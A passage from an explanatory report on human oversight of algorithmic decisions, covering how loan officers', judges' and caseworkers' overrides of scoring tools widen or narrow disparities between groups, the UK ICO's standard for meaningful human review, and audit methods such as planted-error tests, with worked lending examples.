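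The reply is even stronger where a measured disparity has legal consequences. Under the three-step test, an employer whose tool produces a disparity must show that the tool is related to the job, which is the question Narayanan says bias audits avoid. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question under civil rights law for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. An employer would have trouble showing this for software that scores applicants higher when a bookshelf is visible.

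This defence depends on someone making employers answer that question. If courts adopt the Office of Legal Counsel's presumption that selection procedures are job-related, an employer could in most cases avoid having to show that its software works, whether it passes or fails a bias audit.

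## How human overrides change the fairness of outcomes

A fairness filter on the algorithm's recommendations does not control what officers decide afterwards. Suppose the lender lowers its cut-off to 190 for everyone, which brings the selection-rate ratio to 0.80 and satisfies the filter. In one month, officers still refuse 360 people above the cut-off.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 |
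| Algorithm recommends approval | 6,000 (75%) | 1,200 (60%) |
| Officer refuses anyway | 240 (4% of those) | 120 (10% of those) |
| Lender finally approves | 5,760 (72%) | 1,080 (54%) |

The ratio of the final approval rates is 54 / 72 = 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. The filter does not flag this because the ratio for the recommendations is still 0.80. The high-side override rate does not reveal the problem either, since it is 360 / 7,200, or 5%, half the 10% that many bankers once considered the limit.

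The final ratio equals the recommended ratio multiplied by the share of group B's recommended approvals that survive review, divided by the same share for group A:

0.80 × 0.90 / 0.96 = 0.75.

If a lender's recommendations only just pass, therefore, even a small difference in how often officers refuse the two groups can make the final decisions fail. With this pattern of overrides, the recommendations would need a ratio of about 0.85 for the final decisions to reach 0.80.

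Overrides can also narrow a gap, if officers rescue people the algorithm misjudges.

### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The European Commission's research centre tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory algorithm. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for doing a job. They also played a game that stood in for repaying a loan. Each received 100 units of play money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to return to the lender.

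The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality. Leaving them out lowered accuracy from 92% to 85% in the banking version, although the researchers did not check either figure on a separate set of applicants.

Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 worked without AI, 474 had advice from the fair model and 477 from the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

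The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals using this model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those using the fair model that it avoided this problem. The two groups followed their models equally often.

Without AI, the decision-makers had favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. Advice from the fair model removed the bias against men, while advice from the generic model turned it into a bias against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. The fair model ignored both gender and nationality, so it is unclear why it removed the gender bias but did not reduce the nationality bias.

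The fair model reduced a bias against men, so the result is weak evidence that such a model would help women where employers disfavour them. The professionals often rejected the advice, but they did not selectively reject discriminatory recommendations. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most of them would have earned more by always following the advice.

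Before choosing, participants had stated which kinds of applicant they favoured. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italian ones. These preferences also influenced their choices, about equally with the fair model, the generic model and no model. So the advice did not increase the effect of prejudice, as some researchers had feared it would, but it did not reduce it either.

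Participants in an American experiment imitated the AI much more closely. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 jobs, including nurse practitioner and housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. The candidates were all men with similarly strong work histories, and their names and club memberships signalled their race.

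Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. They did so whether the bias matched common stereotypes or reversed them. Some of the simulated bias was extreme, but the moderate version copied preferences that the researchers had measured in real language models. For example, when white and Black candidates were compared for high-status jobs, the moderately biased AI favoured the white candidate in 83.5% of recommendations.

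The résumé readers may have followed the advice more closely because the candidates were about equally good, which left them little reason to disagree. The European professionals could cite a better interview or a higher income as a reason to disagree. A loan officer with a thin file and a few minutes to read it is in much the same position as the résumé readers.

### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

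People can also widen a gap between groups by following the same advice more readily for one group. In a 2019 experiment, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict defendants' behaviour using a risk score. Seeing the scores led participants to make higher risk predictions for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants.

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, so that these defendants could await trial at home without paying. Judges already had access to the risk ratings before this change. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) therefore uses about 142,000 cases to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction.

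Before the change, judges granted this lenient bail to Black and white defendants at similar rates. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but by only 9.4 points for Black defendants, leaving Black defendants 9.3 points less likely to get lenient bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average. Nearly two-thirds of the gap came from judges departing from the recommendation.

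Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect came from differences between judges rather than from individual judges responding differently by race. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, for defendants of either race. When Albright let the recommendation's effect vary by judge in the analysis, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

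The lender could produce its own gap in the same way. Suppose it has two branches, and officers at each branch refuse both groups at the same rate.

| | Group A above the cut-off | Group B above the cut-off | Share refused, both groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Branch 1 | 5,000 | 200 | 2.5% |
| Branch 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 11.5% |

Branch 1 refuses 125 people in group A and 5 in group B, and branch 2 refuses 115 in each. The totals are 240 and 120, as before, so the final ratio is again 0.75. An investigator looking for officers who treat the groups differently would find none. The remedy would be to ask why branch 2 refuses so many people above the cut-off.

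The reason Kentucky's judges differed is less certain. Albright suggests that a lenient recommendation gives judges less political protection in racially mixed places, but the link with the share of Black defendants is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for rural counties. The racial findings rest on the earlier draft, because the conclusions of the later version, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), cover the recommendation's effect on leniency but not race.

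Kentucky's judges also reduced the reform's overall effect. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), the pretrial release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose by four, from 63% to 67%.

Judges in Virginia often spared young people the longer sentences that following a risk tool would have brought. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges departed systematically from the tool's recommendations, which suggests that they had aims other than those the tool was designed for. The tool did not reduce imprisonment or detectably improve public safety, although imprisonment would have fallen overall if judges had strictly followed the recommendations.

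*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), an earlier version of the same study, adds in its abstract that judges were more likely to follow leniency recommendations for white defendants. The 2024 abstract does not repeat this. The finding fits the Kentucky results but is weaker evidence. Judges' discretion in Virginia may well have protected young defendants while putting Black defendants at a disadvantage.

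### Call workers who narrowed the gap

The main counterexample is the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where workers often noticed wrong scores. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues analysed four years of its decisions on which reports to investigate. The disparity between investigation rates for Black and white children was 9% with the workers' decisions, compared with the 20% it would have been if the county had followed the algorithm alone. In interviews, workers said they considered the family's whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limits.

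The case shows that people with discretion can make outcomes more equal without a rule that tells them to. But a smaller disparity does not show that the workers made the right decision about each child. The disparity could have shrunk because they spared Black families needless investigations, which would be a clear gain, or because they missed children in danger, which would be a serious harm.

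### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably how much reviewers know beyond the model's inputs. The call workers had heard the report and could look up the family's records. The European professionals saw the same six characteristics that the generic model used, and the résumé readers had little besides the résumés and the AI's advice. Reviewers with little or no extra information can disagree with an algorithm only by weighing the same facts differently, and their own preferences easily affect how they weigh them.

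The lender can change this. An officer who phones an employer may learn that an applicant with a short credit history has a permanent contract, while one who only rereads the score and the form has no new reason to approve anyone. But even useful information can widen a gap between groups if officers seek it more often for one of them, for example because they find those applicants easier to talk to.

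McKay points out in *Who decides* (2025) that lenders and judges see their mistakes only after lenient decisions, when a borrower defaults or a defendant misses court. An officer who worries about blame will therefore refuse too often, and more of the unwarranted refusals will fall on the group with more borderline files.

A recommendation can shift blame away from the person who follows it. In Albright's account, Kentucky's judges became more lenient partly because the legislature now shared responsibility if a released defendant committed a crime. A lender could likewise assure loan officers that they won't be blamed for defaults on loans they approved in line with the score. This would discourage refusals made out of caution, but it would also give officers less reason to check an approval that looks wrong.

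The effect on groups also depends on the scores at which officers disagree with the algorithm. With the cut-off at 190, officers are most likely to worry about people who score from 190 to 209. These people make up 1,000 of group A's 6,000 recommended approvals (17%), but 300 of group B's 1,200 (25%). Suppose officers refuse 24% of each group in this range and nobody above it. They would refuse 240 people in group A and 72 in group B, and the final ratio would fall to 0.78 even though officers had treated people with the same score alike.

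The lender can use this to break down the 120 refusals in group B. If all 240 refusals in group A fell in that range, equal treatment there would account for 72 of the 120. The other 48 would need a different explanation, such as a strict branch, missing documents or prejudice. The 72 may still be unjustified, because the officers may have been wrong to refuse so many people in that range.

### Do warnings help?

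Warning reviewers about bias may not prevent biased overrides. In the Commission's experiment, a warning did not make professionals follow the generic model less than the fair one. Some of the résumé readers instead took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations, here between race and social status. Taking the test before the screening raised the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by 13%. This effect was small compared with that of the AI's advice, and the experiment does not show whether it would last through months of routine work.

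In another experiment, reported in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal training to grant or deny parole to invented candidates. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's bias. The gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates averaged 26.6 points when they decided alone, 16.7 with the recommendation, and 11.1 with the recommendation and chart.

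This improvement is hard to interpret because participants decided only 8 cases alone, compared with 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. A gap in either direction counts as bias, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer cases. The last column shows the average gap that chance alone would produce for a person with no racial bias who judges 60% of cases correctly, which is about how accurate participants were in every condition.

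| Condition | Cases | Reported gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| With AI | 16 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| With AI and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

The reported gaps follow the pattern expected from chance and are no larger than chance would produce. Daish and colleagues write that a simulation before the study found no significant variability from the unequal numbers of cases, but the calculation above suggests that this variability could account for the whole fall. A fair test would give participants the same number of cases in each condition.

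Other results give little reason to expect the chart to help much. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, and participants agreed with the AI about as often with the chart as without it. They also found the system harder to use with the chart. The AI's advice was deliberately unrelated to the right answer and the bias figures were simulated, so the experiment shows little about how people would use a true warning about a good model.

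### Three remedies

The lender can apply its fairness filter to final decisions, track overrides by group, or limit the direction in which officers may override.

A filter on final decisions would have flagged the ratio of 0.75, whatever its cause. But if the filter corrected the ratio automatically, it would have to turn 72 of group B's 120 refusals into approvals, without data on which applicants the officers had refused for a good reason, such as a job lost since the application. In the United States, choosing those 72 by race or sex would also apply a different standard to one group, which lenders generally may not do. The final ratio works better as a trigger for an investigation.

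Tracking overrides by group helps to find the cause. At the lender's volumes, the difference between refusing 4% and 10% is far too large to be chance, even in a single month. Judging one officer is much harder. Suppose an officer refuses 12 of the 300 people above the cut-off in group A and 6 of the 60 in group B. The rates are still 4% and 10%, but about one even-handed officer in 20 would show a gap at least that large by chance. The lender should pool several months of data before drawing conclusions about individual officers, and compare branches and score ranges as well.

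The lender could show officers these figures. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of its experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and potential biases, and guidelines on when to override. Professionals interviewed after the experiment also asked for more guidance. A monthly figure may tempt an officer to approve someone just to improve it, so the lender should discuss the reasons for particular refusals and not set a target. Many US lenders would lack the group data for such tracking.

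Limiting the direction of overrides requires no group data. If officers may approve people below the cut-off but not refuse people above it, all 360 refusals disappear and the ratio returns to 0.80. New approvals below the cut-off could still lower the ratio, but only if they are very uneven between the groups. Group B has a larger share of its applicants below 190, so approving the same percentage of low scorers in each group raises group B's overall approval rate more. If officers approve 10% of group A's low scorers, they need to approve only 5% of group B's to keep the ratio at 0.80.

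The cost of approving the 360 people whom officers refused depends on how good those refusals were. If officers had picked them at random from the range of 190 to 209, approving them would cost the lender an average of 200 each, or 72,000 a month. If officers had correctly identified people with a 60% chance of default, it would cost 2,600 each, or 936,000 a month. A complete ban on such refusals is therefore reasonable only where they have little to support them. A lender that does not know how good its officers' refusals are could let them refuse people above the cut-off only for a specific, recorded fact and with a second signature.

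This lender should use the final ratio to decide when to investigate and the override records to guide the investigation. In the meantime, limiting high-side overrides is a sensible precaution, because Kentucky's experience suggests that harsher overrides can fall unevenly across groups even when no single decision-maker treats the groups very differently.

### Does oversight make decisions fairer under the AI Act?

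The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to reduce risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, identify three arguments in the literature that a human overseer should make decisions fairer: people can correct a system's bias, be held responsible, and show empathy.

The argument that human review corrects bias has the least support as a general claim. The professionals in the Commission's experiment and the American résumé readers both reproduced the AI's bias, and the professionals added their own. The Allegheny workers reduced a disparity, but they had information that the algorithm lacked. An organisation that relies on this argument should be able to name the relevant information that its reviewers have and the model lacks. If it cannot, correcting the model is a better use of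 its money.

The argument from responsibility rests on the fact that a court cannot hold an AI system liable, whereas an overseer can be made to justify a decision. This works for a single refusal but less well for a disparity that no single person caused. In the lender's two branches, each officer could defend every decision and the ratio would still be 0.75, so someone senior has to answer for the totals. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for lacking provisions on oversight by the whole organisation, the level at which such a gap becomes visible.

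Responsibility can also make decisions worse. A judge who fears blame for what a released defendant does has a reason to demand bail, and a loan officer who fears blame for a default has a reason to refuse the loan. Accountability makes decisions fairer only if reviewers must also explain their harsh decisions, including those whose mistakes would never be seen.

Corrêa and colleagues illustrate empathy with a teacher who extends a deadline after learning that a failing student has an undiagnosed illness or cares for siblings at home. Virginia's judges may have shown similar empathy towards young defendants, whom the tool would have treated more harshly. The hotline workers' attention to a family's whole situation also supports the argument.

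But people do not empathize equally with everyone. The European professionals preferred applicants of their own nationality, and a loan officer may find it easier to imagine the difficulties of someone with a similar background. A lender can reduce this risk by asking every borderline applicant the same question, such as whether anything unusual explains a missed payment, instead of letting officers choose whom to ask.

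## Testing whether human review is real

Asking every borderline applicant the same question helps only if officers ask it and consider the answer. Under the example lender's rules, an officer decides 1,300 files a month. But an officer who studies a file and one who only opens it can leave the same record of a name, a date and a refusal.

In 2019 the researcher Ben Wagner defined *quasi-automation* as using people as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism in an otherwise completely automated decision-making system", according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog post on California's new dismissal law. Wagner warned that rules for purely automated decisions stop applying once a person approves the result, even if the approval changes nothing.

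Rubber-stamp review can also shift blame onto the reviewer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator nearest an automated system takes the blame and protects the technology, despite having had little control over it.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a faulty facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief attributed the failure to "a horrible investigation" rather than to the facial recognition, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The investigation was careless, but the officers had not chosen the system, which the chief himself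 said was wrong 96% of the time.

### How review becomes a formality

Even experts follow wrong advice from a machine. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with an AI's suggested rating. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

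Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the system raised no alert, as when a loan officer never notices a missing card limit. In a commission error, the reviewer follows bad advice despite evidence against it, as when a loan officer refuses an applicant after reading a bank statement that contradicts the score. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, according to the research Green reviews. Training seems to work better when trainees see the system fail.

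Time pressure makes the bias worse, because people who already have an answer tend not to look for evidence against it. People who review flagged social media posts often have only seconds for each one.

Missing information has a similar effect. An officer who sees only the score and the data behind it has nothing to check the score against. An explanation may not help either. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, and their choices got worse when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation. The applicant who scored 200 would face the same risk, because "heavy use of existing credit" sounds convincing and accurately explains why the model gave a low score, but it is false about the applicant.

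Staff may also be penalised for disagreeing, or just for being slow. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many didn't review them properly because managers' targets rewarded volume over accuracy. In 2019 the ICO said that reviewers must feel sure nobody will penalise them for an override, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

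### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS lists the assumptions that lead organisations to trust human oversight too much, and gives an example of each one failing.

| Assumption | Where it failed |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was built for | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot did not detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the driver died |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
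| Automation does not affect human judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when the AI was wrong |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a reoffending score that was only meant to assist them |
| Operators have the authority to decide | Ofqual's advisory group could not change how it applied the grading algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override software that pushed the nose down, and two planes crashed |
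| Operators have the means to override | Advisers in Polish job centres lacked time, training and clear guidelines |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians followed wrong advice that came with simple explanations |
| Oversight makes up for a weak system | IBM's Watson for Oncology suggested unsafe treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge them |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police often had too little training to interpret a domestic-violence risk score |
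| Operators are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| Operators have the right intentions | Robodebt staff worked towards volume targets |

These cases are known because something went wrong, so they do not show how often each assumption fails. The driving and flying cases are also poor guides to lending, since a driver may have only a second to take over, while a loan officer can put a file aside until the next day. Watson and Robodebt are closer to the lender's situation because their reviewers lacked time, knowledge or support rather than fast reflexes.

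Doubt about whether operators can check an automated system goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. An organisation automates a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. The operator cannot redo the calculation and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. A loan officer likewise cannot tell from one file whether a 20% chance of default should have been 15%, but can tell whether the income on the form matches the payslip. The lender can therefore make the task possible by asking officers to check the unverified facts that go into the model.

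The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). Reviewers need a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, real freedom to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning that they are trying to prevent harm. The organisation is responsible for creating these conditions through reasonable workloads, training and a culture in which staff can disagree with the system. An auditor can check the first two conditions at a reviewer's screen, but has to look at how reviewers behave to check the other two.

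### What the UK regulator expects

The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, turns similar conditions into a legal standard. Like the 2017 European guidance, it requires the reviewer to have authority and competence and to consider the relevant data. It also states that the reviewer must step in while the outcome can still change, and must be trained well enough to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.

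The reviewer has to meet these criteria in every case. Spot checks are not enough, because nobody looks at the cases outside the sample. For instance, a British lender could not read 100 of its 2,800 automatic refusals and describe them all as reviewed. The organisation should also record how a person took part.

The ICO's research on recruitment shows that a process can meet the standard for some people and not for others. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool rates job candidates red, amber or green. The manager's training says to review every score, but the manager focuses on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. In a survey the ICO cites, 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

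In its comments on the draft, the US privacy group EPIC objected that the narrow scope leaves a "massive loophole" for cases where a person presses a button but the machine makes the real decision. The red-candidate example partly closes it, since the ICO counts that button press as no involvement at all. But each organisation first judges for itself whether its reviews are meaningful, and an employer that wrongly believes they are will not offer rejected candidates the safeguards.

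The guidance is not yet final. It will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and the ICO was still gathering evidence for that code in the autumn (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

### What an official must know about the system

Suppose a council official reads every benefit claim carefully but does not know whether anyone has tested the risk score that comes with it. The review meets most of the ICO's criteria, and because a person is meaningfully involved, the claimant loses the special safeguards for automated decisions. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an older rule of English public law fills this gap.

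The rule comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside that reached the House of Lords in 1976. A newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools instead of carrying out an approved plan to replace them. It had little time to select pupils for the coming year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to go ahead with the plan.

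In reviewing that order, Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to proceed, not whether the selection procedure would be satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers, so he had not informed himself adequately.

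Huq would apply the same duty to an official who relies on AI. A reasonable official would check the facts of the claim and also whether the system is suitable and reliable for this kind of decision. How far the inquiry must go depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the output. *AI in local decision making*, an article for councils by the law firm Browne Jacobson, also applies the *Tameside* duty to AI. It warns that an authority could run into trouble if it cannot explain where its key data came from or how good they are.

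The duty is not very demanding, though. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that the choice of what to find out is mainly the authority's, and that failing to make a sensible inquiry is not enough to make a decision unlawful. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the present standard is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a recommendation, the more irrational it is to know nothing about the recommendation's quality.

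Courts could use Huq's version without changing the threshold, which is a practical advantage. But an authority could probably satisfy a court with a supplier's validation report that no front-line official has read. The report would show that the authority had made inquiries, but it would not make officials any better at noticing a bad recommendation.

A private lender owes no such duty, but Lord Diplock's questions work well in an audit. The right question for an officer is whether this applicant is likely to repay, not just whether 200 is below 210. An officer without payslips or bank statements lacks the information to answer it.

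### Time and override rates

The auditor can begin with the lender's staffing. Five reviewers who each work 7.5 hours a day for 20 days a month have 45,000 minutes between them, or about 35 minutes for each of the 1,300 files in the review band. If the lender claimed that a person signs every decision, the same five people would have 4.5 minutes for each of 10,000 files, with no time for breaks, meetings or a phone call to an employer.

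These figures are upper limits and averages. An average of 35 minutes could mean 65 minutes on half of the files and 5 minutes on the rest. The auditor should therefore compare review times for approvals and refusals, and for higher and lower scores. A very short time is good evidence that nobody read the file, but a long time is only weak evidence that somebody did, because the officer may have left the file open while doing something else.

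ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, tells organisations to log each override with its reason. If five officers shared the band's files at random, each would get 260. With 720 approvals in total, the average officer would approve 144, and chance alone would put about 95% of officers between 128 and 160. An officer who approved only 40 would be far outside that range. That officer may be rubber-stamping refusals or may be the only one who checks the payslips, so the auditor has to read some of the files to find out.

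High agreement with the algorithm is just as hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, which could mean that the system is good or that officers are careless. In 2019, the ICO was concerned with reviewers who routinely agree and cannot show that they genuinely assessed the output, rather than with high agreement alone.

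A dispute about Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore shows why an auditor needs both kinds of figure. In 2018 a lawyer for the company told US labour officials that its system generated warnings and dismissals over productivity "without input from supervisors". The warehouse had about 2,500 full-time workers, and Amazon dismissed roughly 300 for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. According to SmarterArticles, Amazon replied that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed people, and said supervisors could override the system.

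Three hundred dismissals in just over a year is about one per working day, so supervisors would have had time to investigate each one. But the figures do not include how long supervisors spent on a case or how many dismissals they cancelled, so they are not enough to establish whether the review was real.

The lender should not respond to such doubts with a target for overrides. Green points out that guidance that treats too much agreement as a bad sign encourages reviewers to disagree, although people often override algorithms in the wrong cases. A target would also make the override rate useless as a measure of whether review is real, because officers could meet it by approving a few applicants at random.

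### Decisions before and after the recommendation

A more revealing test is to have officers record their own decision first, then show them the algorithm's recommendation and let them revise it. Suppose the lender takes 200 old files for which senior staff have established the right decision. The algorithm was right in 150 and wrong in 50.

| Right decisions | Where the algorithm was right (150) | Where it was wrong (50) | All files (200) |
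|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Officers' first decision | 105 | 30 | 135 |
| Officers' final decision | 135 | 18 | 153 |
| Algorithm alone | 150 | 0 | 150 |

In these invented results, the recommendation raises the number of decisions officers get right from 135 to 153. But it also leads them to miss 12 of the 30 corrections they would have made on their own. Their final total is only three higher than the algorithm's, so if the lender wants officers to catch the algorithm's mistakes, it is wasting much of their knowledge.

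Having officers decide before they see the machine's recommendation can also improve the review by reducing undue reliance on the machine. Green and the EDPS both cite evidence for this, and some radiologists already work this way. The lender could limit the practice to a random share of files because it takes longer, and make it part of normal work because officers may be more careful than usual in a test.

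In a related check, two officers decide the same file without seeing each other's answers. The EDPS calls this the parallel form of the four-eyes principle. Where there is time for reflection, it prefers a sequential form, in which a second officer reviews the first one's decision. The parallel form is more useful for an audit, because a second officer who sees a colleague's decision may defer to it, just as the first may have deferred to the score.

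### Planted errors

Airport security has a direct way to test X-ray screeners' attention. A system called Threat Image Projection shows them pictures of fictional weapons and other threats at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells them whether they found or missed each one. The ICO's toolkit suggests a similar test for human review of AI, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

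The lender could create 100 invented files that look real and plant an error in each, such as a missing card limit or an income that does not match the payslip. Officers should know that such tests happen, but not when. The tests should not delay real applicants.

Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of the 100 planted errors. If these errors are typical of their kind, the true detection rate probably lies between 22% and 40% (a 95% confidence interval). Results for individual reviewers are much less certain. A reviewer who catches 6 out of 20 could have a true rate anywhere from 15% to 52%, so the lender should not discipline anyone on that basis. The lender would need more than 300 planted errors to know the overall rate to within about five percentage points.

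The test also needs files without errors. If officers query 30 of the 100 faulty files and 28 of 100 sound ones, they are sending back nearly a third of both kinds and hardly detecting errors.

The 30% detection rate is not comparable with the 36% of expected loss that a reviewer must remove to justify a review even at the cut-off. The detection rate is the share of planted errors that reviewers caught, while the loss comes from every wrong decision, including refusals of people who would have repaid and whose files contain no errors. Even if both figures measured the same thing, the test could not show whether reviewers reach 36%, because the range of 22% to 40% includes it.

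In the review band, the algorithm would refuse 1,040 people who would repay, at a cost of 1,040,000. Suppose a quarter of these refusals, or 260, come from data errors that an officer could find. A team of officers that caught 30% of these errors would approve 78 good borrowers and save 78,000, or 7.5% of the loss. The reviews cost 390,000. But the same team might save far more by phoning employers and learning about permanent contracts, and a test with planted errors doesn't measure those savings.

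The test also counts every missed error equally, although one that leads to a default costs the lender five times as much as one that leads to a wrong refusal. The lender can tell only from repayment records whether reviews save more than they cost. The planted errors test only whether officers look at the data. If officers had caught 2 out of 100, the lender could no longer claim that its reviews protect applicants from such mistakes.

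### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

An organisation that runs these tests may find that its reviewers fail them. Green expects this to be the usual result and argues that rules requiring human oversight do little good and also cause harm. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world, mostly laws and bills. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human input.

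His first objection is that people cannot provide the protection these policies promise, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Letting them override the algorithm or explaining its output to them does not reliably help. His second objection is that the policies make flawed systems look safe. An agency can praise an algorithm for being more objective than its staff, then answer critics by pointing to the staff who check it. For example, Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but when criticized, it called the algorithm merely a "second opinion".

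Green's main legal example is *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), in which the state's supreme court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court also upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because a score that may never change a sentence is useless, while one that does change sentences must be good enough for that purpose, and a judge's discretion does not make it good enough.

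He therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it. They would have to show that it is accurate and fair, that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, and that experiments support any planned human oversight. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it. If a decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, the decision can rely mostly on the algorithm, and too much human involvement may make it worse.

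One could reply that the evidence is more mixed than Green's first objection suggests. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* accepts that people often supervise AI badly, but cites drivers who took control from an autonomous car in time and child-welfare workers who corrected wrong advice. It concludes that the law should require tests of human oversight. Green acknowledges the Allegheny hotline study, in which workers caught many errors, and he also proposes requiring experiments. The two positions differ less over testing than over what should happen before a system goes into use.

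Another reply accepts that reviewers are unreliable and designs oversight to allow for it. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) borrows from democratic theory the idea that institutions earn trust by preparing for failure and self-interest. Laux would rotate overseers or limit their terms, have several people share decisions, give each body a narrow remit and let affected people go to court. Organisations would also have to justify using the system and publish the results when they test their oversight. He concedes that this would not make AI free of risk. The arrangement could also fail in an organisation whose norms are biased, as the EDPS notes, since several people with the same prejudice do not correct one another.

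Neither reply fully answers Green's further claim that even perfect oversight would lend legitimacy to a system that should not exist. He means tools such as police facial recognition, which critics oppose more strongly the better it works. His claim is a reason to ban particular systems, but it is a weak argument against reviewing the rest. Few people want to abolish credit scoring, and the question for a lender is whether its reviews are good enough to justify its claims about them.

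His point about blame does apply to the lender. Suppose it has five officers sign all 10,000 decisions, and an audit finds that they miss 70 of 100 planted errors. Disciplining the officers would make them a moral crumple zone, because nobody can check a payslip, call an employer and write up a decision in 4.5 minutes. The EDPS recommends looking for the causes of such failures in how the work is designed. Here, the cause is the manager's decision to give five people 10,000 files. The manager can either hire more reviewers or stop telling applicants that a person has checked every decision.

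## Notice, reasons and appeal

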